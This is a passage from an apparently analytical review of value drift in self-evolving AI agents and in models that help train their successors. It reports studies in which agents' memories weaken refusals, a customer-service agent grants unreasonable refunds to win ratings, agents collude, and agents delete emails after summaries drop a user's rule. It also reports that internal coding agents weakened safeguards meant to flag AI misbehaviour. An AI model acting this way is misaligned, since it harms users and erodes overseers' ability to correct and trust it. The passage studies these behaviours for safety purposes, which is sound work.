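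The formula doesn't include the raw number of updates. An agent that writes 1,000 notes a day, each shifting its behaviour by 0.001 units in the same direction, drifts as fast as one that writes a single note a day with an effect of 1 unit. If the thousand shifts point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the typical net shift is about 0.03 units a day. Pope's ratio counts updates, so we can't use it to predict how far values will drift.

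The size of the deviation depends on the ratio of drift to correction. A daily check that removes only a sixtieth of the deviation also gives 60*d*, so checking thirty times as often doesn't help if each check removes so little. If the check can't detect a kind of change at all, *q* is zero and the deviation keeps growing. A complete reset, with *q* at 1, limits the deviation to *Td*.

### Memories that weaken refusals

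Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, showed that an agent can drift a long way without any change to its weights. They ran Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model, in SE-Agent, a research system that distils strategies from the agent's past attempts. After the agent had spent three rounds fixing bugs in real software, they asked it to write harmful code, using a standard set of requests called RedCode-Gen.

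Without memories, the model refused 99.4% of these requests, and 0.6% of the attacks succeeded. With its distilled strategies in the context, it refused 54.4%, 20.6% of the attacks succeeded, and the remaining quarter counted as neither. Adding notes about repairing software therefore cut its refusals by almost half. This is a large effect, but it comes from one model after one short run.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, give it broader support. They let seven models gather experience from harmless web and household tasks, with the weights frozen, then measured how many harmful requests succeeded. When the agents used a fixed store of earlier experience, the success rate rose for every model on all three sets of tests. A longer context can itself disturb a model, so in a second experiment, where memories accumulated during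 use, the researchers also replaced the memories with extra description of the same length. On the web tests, the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded were:

| Model | No memories | With memories | Same length, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

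The content of the memories, rather than their length, explains nearly all of the increase. The team read cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that the memories mostly described how to get things done and rarely when to stop. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

However, part of the increase comes from a gain in skill. In 18 to 39% of the household cases that turned unsafe, depending on the model, the memories mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so an action that used to fail now worked. These agents were already willing to do harm and became better at it. The fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues measured is better evidence of a change in what an agent is willing to do.

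Whether this counts as a change in values depends partly on the definition. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that attacks succeed much less often once researchers remove the accumulated memories, so the change is in the memories and not in the model. People's learned values relate to their drives in roughly the same way, although nobody can remove a person's upbringing. Shao and colleagues also told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide for itself. Successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1% and refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, which suggests that some of the drift came from the agent treating its memories as instructions.

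### Learning to please

An agent can also learn to pursue a proxy from its memories. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models as memories. In one medical case, the agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases with these memories and in none without them. Advising the models to treat the memories only as references lowered the figure to 51.4%.

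The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so these percentages measure how strongly memories can steer a model, not how often an agent would gather such memories on its own. To test whether an agent would, they let a customer-service agent build up its own memory over 100 simulated rounds. Its behavior was steady until round 60, then abruptly got worse. The researchers found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and had then begun to associate refunds with good ratings.

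Because *d* is constant in the drift model, the model would not capture an event like this. Developers checking at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, but by round 60 most of the damage had been done. Average drift is therefore a poor guide to how often developers should check an agent whose behaviour can change after a single reward.

Dabas and colleagues found a subtler version of this problem in all eight models they tested. They stored traits of the user, such as thrift or impatience, in the agents' memory and observed how the agents set their tools' options in tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The rate of worsened settings ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 across models, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. The agents still served their users' preferences, but in tasks where those preferences no longer applied. Filtering memories for relevance did not fully solve the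 problem.

### Tools, workflows and weights

A tool that was safe for one task can be dangerous when an agent reuses it on another. Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of similar tasks, such as unpacking two archive files, the second of which might contain a path designed to overwrite a system file. Agents often wrote a program for the first task and reused it on the second without adding a security check. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. These failures look more like carelessness than a change in values. An agent that wrote a new program each time might also have left out the check, so the figure doesn't show how much harm reuse added.

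An agent's workflow, the order in which it carries out and combines its steps, can also drift. The same team used an automatic search to improve a workflow for programming tasks over 20 rounds. The winning version made three attempts at each task and selected one. The selecting step tended to pick detailed answers, because detail had served as a proxy for quality on ordinary programming tasks, but on harmful requests the most detailed answer was often the most harmful. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, although the model itself was unchanged.

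Changes to a model's weights are harder to undo than changes to its memory. Shao and colleagues found that safety scores fell in every model they tested that had trained itself on tasks it generated. In one of them, further safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training. Developers can delete a bad memory and keep the rest, but to fully undo bad training they have to restore an earlier copy of the weights and lose whatever else the model has learned since.

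### Imitation between agents

Agents that see each other's results can spread a behaviour much as people do when they copy the successful. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, had eight copies of Qwen3-8B play a game for three rounds, each choosing in every round whether to collude. Colluders' capital grew by a fifth if enough agents colluded and shrank by a fifth if too few did, while those who stayed out kept what they had. After each round, all the agents saw what everyone had done and how it had turned out.

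When success required four colluders, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded at first. Reinforcement learning against collusion cut this to 35.7%, but the trained agents' rate then climbed over the three rounds. In one example game, five of the eight trained agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero.

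Colluding benefits an agent on average only if it succeeds more than half the time. If the trained agents had each colluded independently with a probability of 35.7%, a colluder would have found the three partners it needed about 48% of the time. At the untrained rate, it would have found them about 99% of the time. So the training brought the group almost exactly to the break-even point, where chance results in the first round could push it toward or away from collusion.

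This resembles the cultural models in which a value that disadvantages its holders spreads only if it attracts imitators, but here the reward comes within a round instead of a generation. Imitation could also correct collusion, since failure spread through the group as readily as success. Both outcomes depended on whether collusion was rewarded, not on whether it was right, so a group of agents will drift towards whatever its surroundings reward unless someone changes the rewards.

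A second experiment by the same team was more reassuring. Eight agents bargained over a number, with some assigned to push it up and others to push it down. Agents built on GPT-4.1-mini increasingly abandoned their assigned side, and the rate rose faster from about the third round. For a smaller model that the researchers had trained to keep to its role, violations stayed low through all six rounds. The effects of training can evidently last under social pressure in some settings, though six rounds is a short trial.

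### Rules lost in summaries

Summarising an agent's context can remove a rule without changing anything else about the agent. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the software summarised its context. A scripted message then told it to continue but didn't approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

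The rule survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing and in 2 of the 25 where it was present. When the researchers repeated the rule after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In at least one case the summary had also recast the job as deleting promotional mail, which may explain why repeating the rule didn't prevent every deletion.

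*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) compared seven models on nine tasks, each with a rule such as never emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke the rule while it was in the context. After the context was summarized, the models broke it 30% of the time, compared with 47% when they had never received it. Summarizing thus raised the violation rate most of the way to the rate without the rule, as one would expect if the models had lost an instruction and kept their values. A panel of three models judged whether the rule had survived in 81 of the summaries. None of the 18 sessions where it had survived had a violation, but 40% of the other 63 did.

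Summaries raised violations by 50 percentage points for ordinary company policies, which the models had not learned in training, but by only 6 for norms they had learned, such as not leaking passwords. In a smaller test, summaries caused no violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of instructions that the software leaves intact. When the user had stated the same rule in conversation, violations rose by 50 points.

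Chen also swapped the models that wrote the summaries. GLM-5.1 had no violations after its own summaries in the main experiment, but it broke the rules 53% of the time when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek's model. Its good record came from how it summarised, not from any firmer commitment to the rules. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. At 300 words, 88% of the rules survived, compared with 23% at 15 words.

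How serious the problem is depends heavily on the models and the tasks. Wang and colleagues tested several methods on long artificial contexts and found that summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% survived the next summary. Summaries lost users' descriptions of what to build only 6% of the time, but lost instructions on how to work, or what not to touch, about 36% of the time. An agent can reread its files to see what it is building, but a prohibition often exists only in the conversation.

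Losses also accumulate over repeated summaries. In one of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, the task began with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two. Each summary is based on the previous one, and nothing restores a lost rule, so *q* is zero. Newer models did better. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for the older GPT-5.3-Codex. But agents that broke the rules had started doing so before the first summary, so forgetting can't explain why they began.

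*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that rewriting, rather than shortening, causes the loss. It cites a study in which agents solved as many software problems when placeholders replaced old results as when a model summarised them. This is weak evidence because, as Salle and colleagues note, the study always kept the original task in the context, so the task's rules could not disappear. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a method that kept only the five most recent turns, without rewriting anything, saved none of the constraints placed at the beginning.

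The remedy is fairly simple. Wang and colleagues extracted the constraints before each summary, stored them separately and added them back afterwards, which preserved over 90% of them. Chen reinserted the rules after every summary, which took about 47 tokens, and violations returned to zero. Repeating the rules should not have worked so well if the agents' values had changed.

### How much agents keep of what they learn

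Agents would have to accumulate what they learn to repeat the human story, and current agents do this poorly. Chen and colleagues tested continual learning by giving an agent based on Gemini 3.6 Flash a series of 100 to 200 tasks, with the type of task changing every 50. They compared three ways for the agent to learn without changing its weights. Average accuracy started at about 62%. By the end, retrieving notes on similar tasks had raised it by 2.5 percentage points, rewriting a shared set of instructions by 3.7, and editing the whole harness by 1.4.

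Later lessons overwrote earlier ones. In one series of tasks, the agent had to ask users for missing details in the first half, while tasks in the second half already included them. The method that rewrites instructions raised the agent's rate of asking from about 5% to 29.8% in the first half. It rewrote the instructions again in the second half, and the rate fell to 11.2% on tasks with missing details. Accuracy on those tasks had risen by 15.5 points, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained.

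Separate notes avoided some of this, but about half of the retrieved notes came from the wrong kind of task because the two kinds looked so alike. A reversal undid much of the earlier change, as with the TYK2 gene variant.

This limits how much culture such agents can build up, at least over a few hundred tasks. It does less to limit drift in how safely they behave, because a few notes were enough to halve an agent's refusals.

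Some of what researchers call misalignment is also a loss of skill. Han and colleagues trained a small model to use a calculation tool on mathematics problems, then gave it rounds of easy problems that it could solve without the tool. By the fifth round, it used the tool on 17.2% of hard problems, down from 57.3%, and its accuracy on them had fallen from 59.2% to 45.2%.

The paper presents this as an agent abandoning its training for self-interested strategies. But by the experiment's own scoring, skipping the tool left the agent worse off on the hard problems. It saved 0.5 units each time, or about 0.2 per problem on average, while the drop in accuracy lost about 0.7. A bad habit picked up on easy problems explains this better than a new goal does.

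*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses when agents revised their workflows, skills, weights or memories to suit new tasks. For example, workflows adapted to hard customer-service problems accumulated so many checks that they began to reject valid actions on easy ones. When the researchers gave the system information about what had made the original workflow succeed, it scored 52.8% on the easy tasks instead of 41.8%, and also did better on the hard ones.

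### Whether drift levels off

In the drift model, deviation settles at a fixed level if *d* is constant and each check removes some of the deviation. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports a similar pattern within conversations. Models moved away from their intended behaviour as exchanges went on, then levelled off, and reminders of the goal reduced how far they moved. Since they levelled off even without reminders, something in the model or the task must also have acted as a correction.

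The evidence on memory is less encouraging. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the success rate of harmful requests rose early and stayed high. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. Memories of refusing harmful requests reduced the problem but also led the agents to refuse some harmless ones.

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, describes a much worse course, in which drift accelerates and the task success rate falls from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures come from a simulation of 847 workflows, based on assumed characteristics of models such as GPT-4, and not from observing agents in use. The acceleration therefore follows from how Rath built the simulation and isn't evidence that real agents behave this way. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework and reports no experiment of its own, nevertheless cites Rath's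 paper in support of one kind of drift.

Memory can also help an agent keep to its goal. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) notes that agents tend to choose steps that make sense locally and lose sight of the overall aim, and that a stored statement of the goal counteracts this. The effect of memory depends greatly on how the software maintains it. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, agents that only added memories did worse than agents with none once the facts had reversed, while removing contradicted entries kept agents accurate. Agents also took unauthorised actions when summaries left out how much authority a memory's source had, and labelling each memory with that information ended those actions.

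Developers can also reduce *d* by testing each new memory before the agent adopts it. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), one such method kept harmful updates to between 2.5 and 4.5% while improving performance by roughly 9 to 12%, usually using 20 to 40 test calls per update. This shortens the correction interval to a single update for the kinds of harm the tests can detect.

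## Models that help to train their successors

Models now write, filter or grade the data that trains their successors, and they do some of the research used to design those successors. A model that helps in these ways can pass its habits into the new model's weights. Habits there are much harder to notice and remove than a bad note in an agent's memory, which developers can delete.

### Where a value could change

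A developer who wants its next model to give better medical advice might have the current model write 100,000 questions and answers, and have another copy of it throw out those that look wrong. The new model trains on the rest. It then answers new questions several times each, a grading model scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Once the new model passes its tests, it writes and grades the data for its successor.

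In the research loop, models work on the training process itself. An agent proposes a change, writes the code, runs a small experiment and reports the result. Researchers then decide which changes go into the next full training run.

| Step | How a value could change | What developers can do |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes examples | The examples carry its habits, perhaps in ways no reader notices | Mix in human writing; train a second copy without the examples and compare |
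| A model filters them | Examples that resemble its own answers survive | Have people read a sample of the rejects |
| A model grades answers | The new model learns what scores well, such as flattery | Compare the grades with those of people and unrelated models |
| An agent writes training code | A mistake in the scoring rewards the wrong behaviour | Review the code; keep some tests where agents can't alter them |
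| An agent runs and reports experiments | Designs that do well on easily measured tasks win | Repeat the important experiments; test conduct as well as ability |
| Researchers approve the next run | They miss a change because there is too much to read | Delay the run, or go back to earlier weights |

Pope thinks the data loop is the riskier of the two, because he believes models get their values and goals much more from data than from their architecture (the layout of the network) or the settings of the training program. He expects, for example, that switching to another version of gradient descent would hardly affect how nice a language model is. Models that keep refining their own training data could enter strange feedback loops and move away from values compatible with human ones.

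Pope still considers this manageable. Training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations, so developers can roughly predict how new data will change its behavior. Models also already learn from an enormous variety of internet text. Pope argues that if a small part of that text could easily undo their safety training, the training would not work today. He is less sure about the long-term effects of training each model on the previous model's output.

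The argument from variety is weaker for model-written data. Many of the oddities in internet text cancel out because millions of people wrote it, but a single model can write millions of examples that share the same oddity.

Mowshowitz replied that both loops closely resemble the cultural transmission that Pope credits for the human jump in abilities. He compares AIs that improve AI training to people who work out better ways to teach, and AIs that produce training data to people who write lessons for their children. He accepts that odd data rarely breaks today's safety training, and counts this as some evidence in Pope's favour, but he expects more capable systems to absorb more from everything they read.

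This closely resembles cultural change, since in both cases each generation learns from what the previous one produced. But AI developers can run a test that no society could, by training two copies of the same model, one with the doubtful data and one without, and looking for differences.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 and found that data can carry a preference that nobody would see in it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

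1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Another model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without ever receiving the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

A student model trained on lists of numbers from a teacher model can pick up the teacher's preference for an animal. When the teacher favors cats, students asked for their favorite animal sometimes answer "cat", and some add cat jokes. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment on smaller models, using 10,000 lists and asking 50 questions 100 times each. At baseline, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training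 on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when it had its usual system message in both training and testing. With a system message that called it ChatGPT in both, the figure reached 97.9%.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights. They proposed an explanation, which a simplified calculation can show. Suppose the teacher and student begin as copies of one model, and a small change *δ* to the teacher's weights gives it the preference. On any input, their outputs then differ by about *Jδ*, where *J* records how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. A step of gradient descent that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

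*η* × *J*ᵀ*Jδ*

where *η* is the step size. To see whether this change points the same way as the teacher's, we multiply the two together, which gives *η* × |*Jδ*|². A square can't be negative, so copying the teacher on any material, even lists of numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher's weights and usually moves it closer. This applies to the change as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular preference will transfer. If the two models started from different weights, *δ* no longer describes the distance between them and the argument fails.

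Later work shows that a shared base model (one that has had general but no specialised training) helps a great deal but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small Pythia models, which exist in versions that differ only in their starting weights or the order of their training data. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

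| What teacher and student shared | Runs where the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Even in the last group, one student gained 61.1 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so ordinary training may produce less transfer.

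The base model mattered less when the student received more information. In one method developers use to train small models from large ones, the student writes text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The researchers had removed mentions of bears from the text, but the teacher's probabilities still included the word. When they also excluded 43 animal-name tokens, transfer fell sharply, though some remained when the teacher and student had the same base model.

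### How much this should worry developers

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a common method that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on context. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in 12.9% once the researchers removed its usual system message. Tang and colleagues dispute part of this, because they found transfer in a Pythia model after training all its weights. The two teams used very different models and settings, so both results may be right.

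Simple preferences also pass on more easily than complex ones. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the basic procedure gave meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and that it failed for the idea that AI is superior to humans. The paper also presents a stronger method, so the failure may not be a permanent limit. Misalignment can pass on too. When Cloud and colleagues used misaligned teachers, the students became misaligned after training only on filtered lists of numbers.

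Developers seldom train models on lists of random numbers, and ordinary text can carry more than these lists can. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between unrelated families of models through filtered text. Teacher and student models are also likely to be related, as Solar Open 2 and its predecessor are. A company that trains several products from one base model creates the conditions in which transfer is strongest.

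These results count against the first of Pope's reasons for confidence, since naming a favourite animal isn't similar to continuing a list of numbers. They fit better with his warning about indirect effects. Tang and colleagues gave teachers the same preference through different sets of documents. Teachers that read the preference at the start of each document passed on much less of it than teachers that read it at the end, although both groups were about as biased. Developers therefore have to test the student as well as the teacher, and compare that student with one that had a different teacher.

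Reading the data won't reliably reveal a preference either. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the teacher's answers with random draws that matched only how often each number had come first. In Pythia, these lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer, although no single list contained anything suspicious.

### Over many generations

In these experiments, models pass on a preference only once, and whether it would last depends on how much of it survives each generation. The teachers in the Pythia experiments had an almost complete preference for their animal, and a typical student with the same base model increased its preference for that animal by about 35 percentage points. If every student then taught another and passed on the same share, about 12% of the original preference would remain after two generations and 4% after three. It would fade like a disadvantageous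 value that parents pass to too few of their children.

A liking for bears could spread if something in the loop favoured it. Suppose the model that grades answers has the same liking and gives slightly higher scores to answers that express it. To keep the liking from fading, grading would have to multiply what remains of it by almost three in each generation. That is a large increase for a preference that has little to do with most answers. Flattery could reach that rate more easily because it can raise the score of almost any answer.

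A good value can also weaken without a rival value replacing it, as safety did in the self-trained models that Shao and colleagues tested. But that self-training took place within one generation. A test across generations would need two lines of models, one in which each model learns from its predecessor's output and one in which each learns from human writing, with every generation given the same questions about values. If the lines moved steadily apart, training on predecessors' output would be changing the models' values. If the gap opened and then stayed constant, something in training would be limiting that change.

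### How fast the research loop runs

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how much the company's coding agents contribute to research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that the rise may partly reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over, rather than greater ability. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

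People still make the main decisions. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's researchers set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

An agent can finish a task without improving the next model. The most direct estimate of overall progress comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main result is that models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have gained on an index of many benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

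The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes every developer's models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the conclusion is hard for outsiders to check.

If the pace of progress really has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to contribute three times as much as before to double the total.

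Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × computing power)

so tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and gets four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because the easiest improvements go first and later ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, took a different route. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and concluded that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

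OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt that AI has doubled progress at Anthropic. Grendel1209 (2026), a pseudonymous reader of OpenAI's charts, points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that researchers' use of agents rose about 900% from July while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that if AI had doubled Anthropic's progress, OpenAI should show clearer gains too, since its models are not far behind. But the number of experiments may be a poor guide to progress, because computing power could limit it while agents help researchers choose better experiments.

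Google DeepMind has given two accounts of how AI affects its own progress. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The following month, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities. Both accounts can be true, because AI can contribute a great deal while progress only stays steady, if improvements are becoming harder to find. The October account is better evidence about speed because it describes a measured rate.

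Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Measured acceleration so far ranges from none to roughly threefold, depending on the laboratory and method. That is far below the factor of 100,000 in Pope's calculation, but values could still drift further between corrections if correction doesn't speed up too.

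### Whether correction speeds up too

Natural selection became stronger for some traits in the Bronze Age, but it still acted once per generation, and no human invention sped it up. AI developers, by contrast, can use the tools that speed up their research to check their models faster too. Agents can write new tests, run them overnight, search records of a model's behaviour and try out ways of retraining it.

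Pope gives another reason to expect old methods of correction to keep working. He listed eight alignment techniques, such as training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances in how researchers build and train models. He expected none of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques, even though the researchers had not tried to keep them compatible, but he expected some combinations to need ordinary engineering work. His main exception is any technique that depends on the details of a model's internal structure, since a new design may change them.

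Developers can also assign more people to the problem. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's work on safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, grew by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracks. OpenAI attributes this to new hires, staff who changed jobs within the company, and the aftermath of a July incident that involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Natural selection could never respond to a failure within months. But the increase came partly after the incident had already happened, and it doesn't show that the extra work succeeded.

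The case against is that agents improve fastest on tasks with a clear score, which alignment often lacks. A program can measure whether new code makes training faster, but it is much harder to score whether a model would stay honest where nobody could check. If AI speeds up research on abilities more than research on values, each new model will have more changes that people don't understand. Mowshowitz makes a related objection to Pope's lists. Tests on today's models are evidence about later ones only if the techniques keep working as abilities grow, which is the point in dispute.

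Agents that help to correct AI models can also undermine that correction. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said in an incident report of 20 October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If a laboratory's agents maintain its tests, a fault in one generation of models can make the same fault harder to find in the next. A checker that shares a base model with the system it checks may also share its blind spots.

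The need for human judgement also limits how much faster checks can become. Suppose people have to do a share *h* of the work of checking a new model, and agents do the rest ten times as fast as before. Checking then takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/10 of its former time. If research doubles in speed, checks have to take half as long to keep up, so people can still do up to 44% of the work. If research becomes five times as fast, people can do only 11%. METR's assessment took eleven weeks and about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved as much in those weeks as they would once have improved in about 21 weeks.

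In the model of drift and correction, faster research raises the daily drift *d*, and faster checking shortens the interval *T* between checks. If the pace of research doubles but checks come only 1.5 times as often, the deviation grows by a third. Faster checking has no effect on the deviation if *q*, the share of it that each check removes, is zero.

The most important measurement is therefore how *q* changes from one generation to the next. A laboratory could estimate it by planting flaws, such as a hidden preference or a habit of flattering the grader, in copies of each new model. A team that didn't know what the flaws were would have a fixed time to find and remove them. The laboratory would record how many flaws the team found, how many came back after further training, and how far its newest models had advanced in the meantime. If the team kept removing the same share while research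 accelerated, and finished sooner each time, that would be strong evidence for Pope's view that correction can keep pace. A falling share would support Mowshowitz, even if the checks became much faster.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good result would be less conclusive than a bad one. The laboratory could reduce this problem by letting some flaws arise naturally, for instance by training a copy with a faulty grader so that it learns whatever scores well. OpenAI has renewed a proposal that laboratories publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, which would show how fast research is moving. Publishing the results from planted flaws as well would show whether the ability to correct models is keeping pace.
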